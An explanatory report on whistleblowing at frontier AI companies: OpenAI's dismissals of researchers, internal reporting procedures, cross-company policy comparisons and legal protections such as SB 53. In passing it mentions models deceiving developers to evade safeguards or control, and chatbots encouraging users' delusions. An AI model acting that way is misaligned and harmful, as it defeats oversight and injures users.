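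OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key part in trying to remove Altman five months earlier. That connection is another possible motive for firing Aschenbrenner, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

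Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and taken his concerns to the board. The official reason for his dismissal was mainly that he had shared a different document, a set of brainstorming notes, with outside researchers six months earlier. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had removed sensitive material from the notes, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

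Aschenbrenner also says someone told him that he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo, according to thezvi. If OpenAI did say this, and if the law protected his memo, he would have a strong case on both steps of the legal test. The remark would show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and that without it he would have kept his job with a warning. But Aschenbrenner is the only public source for the remark. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

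If Izmailov did not criticise OpenAI's security, his dismissal suggests that the company fires people for leaks whether or not they are critics. But outsiders would need to know what he and Aschenbrenner each shared to judge whether the cases were alike.

The 2024 and 2026 cases both involve outside safety researchers and material that an employee says he had cleared of secrets. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, which let the public judge how serious it was. thezvi notes that this made OpenAI look worse and suggests that it may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 case. That is plausible, but ordinary legal caution would also explain why OpenAI said less in 2026. Girish Sastry, a former employee whom thezvi quotes, sees a habit of giving "vague explanations" and waiting for people to forget. The two cases are consistent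 with that, but two is a small sample, and people who feel wronged are more likely to tell their stories.

### Retaliation rates in other industries

Nobody has published a retaliation rate for AI companies, and figures from other workplaces vary widely. In the US Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced reprisal or threats of it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that surveys workplaces, found that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

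These surveys record what employees believed, and no one investigated the individual cases. Some employees mistake an ordinary bad review for retaliation, and others miss a promotion because of retaliation but never find out. Surveys also often count social slights, such as colleagues no longer talking to the person, as retaliation alongside dismissals. The rise from 44% to 79% in three years is so steep that part of it may come from differences in who answered or how they understood the question.

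A survey of current employees can also miss the worst cases. If 100 people report a problem, 30 suffer retaliation and 10 of those lose their jobs, a later survey of the remaining 90 would show 20 cases, or 22%, and no dismissals. These surveys also mostly cover misconduct, while many concerns at an AI company are about lawful decisions. The survey figures can't show whether OpenAI retaliated against anyone, but they make it unsafe to assume that retaliation is rare.

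### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back things they are allowed to say because they fear a penalty, often after seeing someone else punished. For example, a researcher might stop answering METR's authorised questions. Not sending a reporter the design of Astra is not a chilling effect, because the researcher is obeying the confidentiality rule.

This can happen even if a dismissal was justified, because the remaining staff can't see the evidence. Suppose an OpenAI employee used to put the risk of being dismissed for an authorised conversation with an outside evaluator at 1%. After three colleagues lose their jobs, the employee thinks there is a 40% chance that the company fired them for such conversations, and that, if it did, the risk is 20%. The employee's overall estimate is now 8.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%), more than eight times what it was.

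The evidence that this happened at OpenAI is mostly second-hand. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. thezvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear, legal advice or ignorance of the facts. People familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic were still describing them to Axios in late November, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. But talking anonymously to a reporter is a poor substitute for talking openly to an evaluator who can check the logs.

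A better measurement would compare OpenAI with a similar company that had no such dismissals. If OpenAI's safety staff raised 40 concerns a month before October and 24 afterwards, while the number at the other company fell from 40 to 36, the dismissals might account for the difference of 12 a month. But OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in late September, which could have given staff fewer concerns to raise. Researchers could partly correct for this by dividing the number of concerns by the number of incidents that automated monitors flagged. The comparison might still understate the effect, because employees at the other company read the same news and may also have become less willing to raise concerns.

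An outside group could also run an anonymous survey asking staff at several companies about the same hypothetical situations, such as whether they would tell an evaluator about a flaw that their manager considered minor. Nobody seems to have published such a survey from before October, so it is too late to measure the change at OpenAI this way. A survey now would at least provide a baseline for measuring the effect of the next dismissal.

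OpenAI's assurances can't do much to reduce the fear of retaliation, because a company that did punish critics would give the same assurances. thezvi argues that OpenAI has to send signals that would be hard to fake, and show that working openly with outside evaluators doesn't harm a person's career. It could start with written rules on which conversations are safe, and then promote someone whose authorised conversations led to an embarrassing report.

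## Company procedures for handling safety concerns

OpenAI and several of its rivals have internal reporting procedures, which are written rules on how staff can raise a concern inside the company. These procedures set out who receives a report, who looks into it and what the person who made it will hear back.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company reads a new model's safety report, which lists a 2% failure rate on a biological weapons test. The rate in the raw results is 6%, but someone left a batch of bad runs out of the report. The launch is three weeks away, and she suspects that a colleague changed the number to keep it on schedule.

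If she argues in a meeting that the runs should go back in, that is ordinary debate, and her manager can disagree and move on. If she files a report, someone other than her manager has to deal with it. A personnel complaint would be about how the company treats her, for instance if her manager stopped inviting her to meetings afterwards. An external report would go to someone like California's attorney general, who has legal powers to investigate the company. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells staff they can report to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company first. Its examples of such authorities are regulators, law enforcement and legislatures, so a call to an evaluator such as METR would not qualify.

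### Receiving the report

At OpenAI, the researcher could go to her manager, Compliance or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company recommends starting with normal discussion for safety concerns, because people need a lot of context to judge them. This usually makes sense. For example, if the runs are missing because of a software bug, an engineer on her team can probably restore them quickly.

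Telling a manager about a concern works badly if the manager is the person responsible. OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on, but a manager who had dropped the runs himself could thank the employee and do nothing, and nobody else would know she had spoken up. A report through the Integrity Line at least reaches the Compliance team, which tracks each concern.

### Anonymity when five people know

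OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, but the content of a report can still identify her. Suppose she is one of five people who have seen the raw results. If her manager thinks each of them is equally likely to have reported the problem, he would put the chance that it was her at 20%. If she had already objected in a meeting, he might think her ten times as likely as any of the others, and the chance would rise to 10 in 14, or 71%. If 200 people had seen the results, the chance would be less than 5% even after her objection.

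OpenAI asks staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has failed to resolve. Many people who report such a concern through the anonymous line will therefore have already argued the same point under their own names, which makes them easier to identify and removes much of the protection of anonymity.

Investigators can partly hide the source of a concern. If the concern is that a safety report left out some test runs, they could request the raw results of every test in the report, as if for a routine audit, and find the missing runs themselves. This is more convincing at a company that regularly does such audits, and it takes time that a team close to a launch may not have.

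The company can also limit who learns the name of an employee who raises a concern. OpenAI promises to share it only with people who need to know. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies, notes in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a stronger rule, which requires the employee's consent, appears only in the policy's appendix for the European Union.

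### Misconduct or a difference of opinion

Someone then has to assess what kind of problem the report describes. OpenAI separates misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies, from AI safety concerns, which can be any good-faith worry that its technology might cause harm. For misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview people. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review "is not considered a formal investigation".

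Companies have good reason to treat misconduct and disputed judgements differently. Honest researchers can disagree about whether a 6% failure rate is too high to launch, and treating whoever approved it as a suspect would make people afraid to decide anything. But the researcher's report could belong in either category. The runs may have been left out to hide them, which is misconduct, or because a server had crashed, which is a judgement others can dispute. Compliance would have to investigate to find out which happened, but it has to choose a category first, and that choice determines whether it investigates.

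The safety review might still catch the problem if executives saw only the 2% figure, because they would not have had enough information. If they knew about the missing runs and approved the report anyway, the review would fail, because the right people would have decided with all the facts. Compliance could then close the case while the public went on reading the wrong number. A company could avoid this by treating any allegation that someone altered a result as possible misconduct until the evidence shows otherwise.

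Compliance's assessment of a safety concern is hardest to trust when the concern is about a senior executive. OpenAI checks the investigating team for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but its policy describes no such check for safety concerns. The experts Compliance consults may work for the executive in question.

Anthropic has a separate procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), these reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president. This covers a report that accuses the officer by name, but if a team broke the policy and the officer failed to notice, the reporter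 has to decide whether her report is also about him. If the officer and the president both approved the launch she is reporting, neither can judge the report neutrally.

### Investigation and decision

To check the researcher's claim, an investigator needs the raw results and someone who can interpret them. If the model belongs to a compartment, the investigator also needs clearance, and asking the project's leader for it may alert the person under suspicion.

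Routing reports through a company's lawyers creates a different conflict. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier procedure for doing this, because the legal team would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders against internal channels for this reason. OpenAI's 2026 revision gave the coordinating role to Compliance. AIWI welcomed the change but said it was still unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.

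OpenAI's procedure also covers leaks. Its list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure and the use of unapproved communication channels, and Security is one of the teams that may lead an investigation. A researcher who attached a Signal chat about the missing runs to her report might give investigators evidence against herself. The list dates from January 2026, so it partly supports OpenAI's claim that its rules were clear before it dismissed the three safety researchers that autumn, but it doesn't show whether the company enforced them evenly.

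After gathering the facts, OpenAI's investigator discusses them with partners such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". If a junior engineer left out the runs on his own initiative, his manager can probably handle it fairly. If a vice president told him to do it, the appropriate manager may be the chief executive, who also wants the launch to go ahead. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. But AIWI found no separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders, though it says California law requires one.

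Even a prompt investigation may finish too late. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Even if Compliance meets both targets, the model still launches on day 21, so customers could have the model and the wrong failure rate for nine days before the researcher gets an update.

OpenAI's policy does not give Compliance the power to delay a launch. That power would be easy to abuse, because anyone who lost an argument about a release could file a report to reopen it. Here it would be enough for Compliance to be able to stop the company from publishing the disputed figure until someone outside the team had recalculated it from the raw results, which should take only days.

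### The answer and the appeal

The researcher needs a specific answer, partly because she may know something the investigator missed. If Compliance tells her only that it has resolved the matter, she can't tell whether anyone put the runs back. OpenAI promises to be as open about the outcome of a misconduct case as privacy and its legal obligations allow. For safety concerns, it promises only to say when the review has ended, and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction". That warning is fair, but Compliance could still tell her which failure rate was right and why, without naming the person who changed it.

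OpenAI may also contact the person who reported a concern 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation. It says this applies to certain types of concern and gives retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace as examples. A researcher who reported a false test result would need this follow-up just as much.

AIWI found nothing in the policy about appealing the answer to a report, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with it. She could file the same report again, but it would go back to the same team.

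An appeal to the board would help most when the complaint is about an executive. However, directors get most of their information about a model from executives, and few could check a test result themselves. If a researcher appealed over missing test runs and the same executives summarized her appeal, the directors might never learn about the missing runs. The board would need an adviser who could read the raw results and did not report to the chief executive.

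Some disputes arise because specialists honestly disagree about what results mean. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate procedure for what it calls differing professional opinions. An AI company could ask two or three specialists who had no part in the decision to set out both positions in writing and say which they find stronger. The board would then read the full argument of the researcher who raised the concern, and she would get a reasoned answer even if the decision went against her.

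### Comparing the companies

In January 2026, AIWI called OpenAI's whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive public one from any frontier AI company. Anthropic had published only its procedure for the Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. Much of the public information about the unpublished policies comes from *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It reproduces companies' answers to a survey. Meta did not answer, according to Axios (2025), so the table omits Meta. An asterisk marks a company's own description of its policy.

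| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The whole policy | The procedure for the Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's code of conduct | No policy |
| Whom it covers | Employees, interns, contractors; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, research collaborators, people who help whistleblowers, suppliers with access to company systems* | Employees* |
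| What people may report | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or safety policy, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, misleading claims* | Breaches of law* |
| Who handles reports | Compliance, Employee Relations or Security for misconduct; Compliance with experts for safety | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The board or its audit committee, Compliance or Legal, and HR share responsibility* | Compliance or Legal is responsible* |
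| Independence | Can investigate senior management without approval* | Can investigate senior management without approval* | Can investigate senior management without approval* | Can investigate senior management without approval* |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection* | Yes, with technical protection* | Yes, but no technical protection specified* |
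| Feedback | Misconduct: two business days, then 30 days; safety: notice when the review ends | Messages through an outside platform | Acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30, outcome within 90; reporters may go to the board or a regulator if the company misses a deadline* | No set deadlines* |
| Evidence of use | None published | Some information shared in a review with METR | None published | None published |

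If the researcher with the missing runs worked at xAI, the company's policy would cover her report only if misstating the result broke the law. In an earlier round of the survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason, because outsiders want to know whether those employees can safely report dangers that affect the public.

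Anthropic's published procedure would cover her report if the misstated result broke a commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise she would have to use one of the company's unpublished policies. According to Anthropic's (2023) log of changes to the policy, the company published a revised procedure in March 2026 with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. She could ask informally whether a team may leave out runs after a server crash, without accusing anyone.

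Former OpenAI employees are in a weaker position than current ones. OpenAI's definition of the people its policy covers doesn't mention them, and they appear only in the appendix for the European Union, so outside the EU they have no clear right to use the procedure. They are still bound by confidentiality agreements that forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

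The row on independence is of little use for comparing companies, because all four chose the strongest answer the survey offered. xAI did so even though it also said its policy set out no specific penalties for managers who retaliate. OpenAI said it fully protects staff who report to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question mentioned journalists and civil society groups, but OpenAI's explanatory note referred only to government agencies. The company's 2026 policy mentions protection for public disclosures only in limited circumstances under EU law. Companies seem to describe their own procedures generously, so a published policy is better evidence than a survey answer.

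Independent raters give companies credit for publishing information and for answering such surveys. In the Future of Life Institute's index for winter 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment, and governance and accountability. Those grades cover far more than whistleblowing. AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

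A company's rating can depend heavily on the method used. Google DeepMind's survey answers describe one of the broadest policies of the four, but an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which AIWI's *AI Companies* cites, put Google in the bottom three. That evaluation covered Google as a whole. DeepMind may have better rules of its own, but outsiders can't check this without the text of its policy.

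### What employees know and expect

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed its call. AIWI argues that these documents contain no trade secrets, which is true of a list of reporting channels and deadlines. The Information reported that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. In December 2025 Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish its policy, and AIWI noted that the company did so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

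AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and found that many did not know about or understand their company's procedure for raising safety concerns. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one person wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedure directly. Another expected that using the official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on how to report. If so, the company was discouraging people from learning how to report.

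AIWI developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. But AIWI's campaign page gives no sample size, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence that some employees are confused or afraid, but not a reliable way to estimate how many.

Their fear of reporting internally has some support from other industries. AIWI cites a finding that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported inside their company. Whether this makes internal reporting riskier than going straight to the regulator depends on what share of whistleblowers start internally. If 75% do, they are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who go straight to the regulator, but if 95% do, the risk is the same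 for both groups. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first reported internally, according to the agency's 2021 report, but they are the successful cases and may not be typical.

AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. It also offers a service that lets them ask outside experts about a concern anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask, for example, whether it is ever legitimate to leave failed runs out of a safety test, and a good explanation might keep her from accusing an innocent colleague.

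Karl Koch, who leads AIWI with Maximilian Nebl, was less hopeful about company procedures after the dismissals at OpenAI. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated the dismissals as a warning about relying on the industry to regulate itself. The reason OpenAI dismissed the researchers is still disputed, but employees have to decide whether to trust the Integrity Line before that dispute is resolved.

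### Evidence from company hotlines

The best large-scale evidence on internal reporting comes from outside the AI industry. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data included how much information each report contained, how thoroughly management reviewed it and what the review concluded. Companies that used their internal reporting systems more actively faced fewer material lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Companies with more reports also received fewer and smaller government fines.

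Companies with more reports have less legal trouble. This is plausible because the number of reports depends on how often staff speak up as well as on how much goes wrong. Suppose one company has 100 problems and staff report 10 of them, while another has 40 and staff report 30. The second company receives three times as many reports, but it has only 10 unreported problems, compared with 90 at the first. Stubben and Welch (2018) warned against reading a high number of reports as a sign of a troubled company in their summary of *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*.

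The study does not establish that the hotlines caused the improvement. A well-run company might encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as careful accounting. According to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*, Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance and internal controls used their reporting systems less, which fits this explanation. Fast-growing companies also used them less. That is a reason for concern about AI companies, which have grown extremely fast.

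The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Anthropic also uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, so the study covers much the same tool. But the reports in the study include complaints about theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Proof usually settles whether a theft happened, whereas people at an AI company may agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is safe. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for an AI safety procedure, because a company could ignore a warning about a rare but catastrophic failure for years without being sued.

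Studying AI companies directly would require data that they don't publish. AIWI wants them to report how many concerns they receive, what share are anonymous, how many people leave after raising one, and how satisfied those who raise concerns are with the process. The request has precedent, since 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has gone furthest among the AI companies by committing to monitor compliance with its procedure through internal and external reviews, but it hasn't said what it will measure.

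Some of these statistics would be risky to publish because the numbers are small. If a company disclosed that it had received one report about a spring launch, and only five people had seen the raw results, those five would soon be under suspicion. To avoid this, the company could combine several years of reports, or let an outside auditor see the details and publish only the conclusions.

With the board's permission, an auditor could also test the procedure by filing an invented but realistic concern about a misreported result. The auditor could then record how long the company took to reply, who learned of the report and whether anyone checked the raw data. If the report accused a senior executive, the auditor would also see whether it reached the board.

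## Legal protection for employees who report a danger

A company that breaks its own promise not to retaliate may be embarrassed, but an employee who has lost a job for reporting a danger needs a court or agency that can order the company to pay. This requires a law that makes the report a protected disclosure, meaning that the employer may not punish the employee for making it. No general federal law in the United States does this for private-sector employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which separate federal statutes protect railway workers, food workers and people who file workplace safety complaints, while state laws and court decisions protect some other workers.

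### Dangers that break no law

Many of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. That works for an accountant who finds false invoices, because fraud is a crime, but much less well for an AI employee who finds a danger that may be legal. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that people can easily trick the model into giving very effective help with a biological weapon. Unless the release violates some law or regulation, California's general whistleblower statute doesn't protect a tester who tells the government.

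Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a danger breaks no law, a tester who describes it in technical detail could therefore be sued as well as fired.

The gap also affects employees who report less extreme dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove that she was dismissed for her objections, she would still need a law that protected them, and a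 launch can be bad for children without being illegal.

### The parts of a protected disclosure

Whether the law protects a report depends on who makes it, what it is about, what that person believes, and who receives it. An honest and accurate report to the wrong person may get no protection. If the report qualifies, the law also determines what remedy the employee gets. The table shows the four conditions and the remedy for each of the main AI rules. The federal bill is not yet law.

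| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| About what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the AI Act; a voluntary code adds systemic risks | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, or a substantial and specific danger that the company has failed to address appropriately |
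| With what belief | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable grounds to believe it | Reasonable belief |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer or a competent authority; the public only in limited circumstances | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or a superior or colleague with power to act |
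| With what remedy | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Depends on national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs |

None of these rules requires the employee to be right. If an alarming test result turns out to come from a software bug, the tester is still protected as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe it at the time. SB 53's anonymous internal channel requires only good faith, so an employee with just a suspicion can use it. She needs reasonable grounds before going to the attorney general, and she may not have access to the logs that would provide them.

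### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its employee protections apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, covered employees are those whose jobs concern critical safety incidents, which include harm from stolen model weights, injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that increases catastrophic risk. An engineer who guards the weights is probably covered, but one who keeps the training computers running probably isn't, even if he is the first to see something alarming in a log.

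The bill as introduced also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI praised in its analysis. The enacted law covers only employees, but it improves on the draft in other ways. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also bars companies from silencing covered employees through contracts as well as through general policies. LawAI had warned that the draft probably wouldn't apply to a nondisclosure agreement with one individual.

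A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
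- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition depends on how bad the worst case is, so it can exclude a risk with greater expected harm than one it covers. A model that will almost certainly kill 40 people falls below the threshold, while a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths (ten expected deaths) could qualify if a court considered 1% a material risk. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that reaches people one at a time. For example, some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, and even if that harmed thousands of people, it would be hard to call it one incident.

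Employees can also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself, which may be more useful. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, explains that this makes the framework's commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A dangerous but otherwise lawful act becomes unlawful if the company has promised in its framework not to do it.

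Every employee in California can use this route, because the state's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a violation of a state or federal statute to a government agency or a superior. But a company can narrow it by promising less in its framework. OpenAI dropped its commitment to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If a company made the same change to its framework today, employees could no longer report the missing tests as a broken promise.

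Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. Each quarter, it must send summaries of the reports to its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. These rules give covered employees more than OpenAI's published policy promises for safety concerns.

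The narrow definition of a covered employee may weaken this anonymity, however, because only a few people are entitled to use the process. A company can avoid this by opening the channel to everyone, as OpenAI does with its Integrity Line.

Kodama and Chen's list of violations that can lead to fines includes failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and breaking the framework, but not retaliating against whistleblowers. An employee whom the company punishes for reporting a danger has to sue.

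### The European rules

The EU has a binding law and a voluntary code that covers more kinds of report. The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. In January, Kodama and Chen expected employees with contracts under EU law to have enforceable protection from August 2026. Each country implements the directive through its own legislation, so employees in France and Ireland may have different remedies. The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, also accepts reports through an online tool.

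Limiting protection to reports of legal breaches matters less in Europe than in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who believes the company has ignored such a risk can usually describe that as a breach. The protection is weakest for an employee who thinks the company has complied with the Act but the model is still too dangerous.

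Companies that sign the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, also promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives authorities information, acquired through work for the company, about systemic risks from its models. According to Kodama and Chen, the promise rules out penalties such as dismissal, negative evaluations and a hostile workplace. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not. The words "any person" could cover a contractor or someone in California, but a company's promise to a regulator doesn't necessarily give that person a right to sue.

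SB 53 may not protect a researcher in San Francisco who uses the European AI Office's reporting tool, because the law covers reports to the state attorney general and to federal authorities.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring 50 victims. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology. An employee could bring a claim within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a limit of ten years. Employers could not use a contract signed before the dispute to force it into private arbitration.

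The bill had not become law by December 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending on 5 November, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block.

Its best chance this year may be the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed amending the defence bill to include almost identical protections. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include controls on chip exports, with the final text due within days. The public could not be sure whether the whistleblower amendment had survived until Congress released that text.

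Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took material from several bipartisan bills. It was 269 pages long and would have had to go through as many as eight committees, so its sponsors broke it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared a House committee in July, but according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none had reached the floor by mid-September.

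The sponsors put the draft's rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which could affect whistleblowers in California even if it never mentions them. As introduced in July, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If a court decided that this also cancelled SB 53's duties, California employees would have fewer state violations to report, although the general law would still protect reports that a company had broken the new federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws in force.

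A narrower bipartisan bill, introduced on 9 October, would protect current and former workers who disclose wrongdoing at businesses under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The bill isn't specific to AI, and "wrongdoing" may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help Trahan more than Grassley, a Republican, but his bill has Democratic supporters who could reintroduce it.

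### New York, Illinois and Utah

According to LawAI, Illinois's whistleblower law protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". At an AI company, it covers employees in any role, not only safety staff, and it applies even if the activity is legal. Most employees in California lack this protection.

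Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and named New York as the exception. LawAI counts Illinois as an exception too. An engineer in either state may therefore be safer reporting a danger that breaks no law than one doing the same job in San Francisco, where most of the industry works.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also add to the violations that employees there can report. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53 but stricter in places. For example, developers will have 72 hours to report most safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. In their short comparison, they don't mention any employee protections in the act itself, so it is safer for employees to rely on the state's general law.

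Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without opposition. But in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The White House opposed the bill as a whole, so the letter doesn't show that it objected to protecting whistleblowers.

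### Four people who report the same danger

Suppose a company in San Francisco finds in testing that its new model gives expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The company plans to release the model. Nothing in its published framework forbids the release, and it has said nothing false about the test result.

The safety evaluator who ran the test writes to California's attorney general. SB 53 protects her because her job, the danger, her evidence and the recipient all qualify. The law excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, so the company might argue that the model only repeats what anyone can find online. She should therefore explain what the model adds. A careful lawyer would probably also tell her to leave out technical secrets that the attorney general doesn't need, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade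 secrets covers only suspected violations of law.

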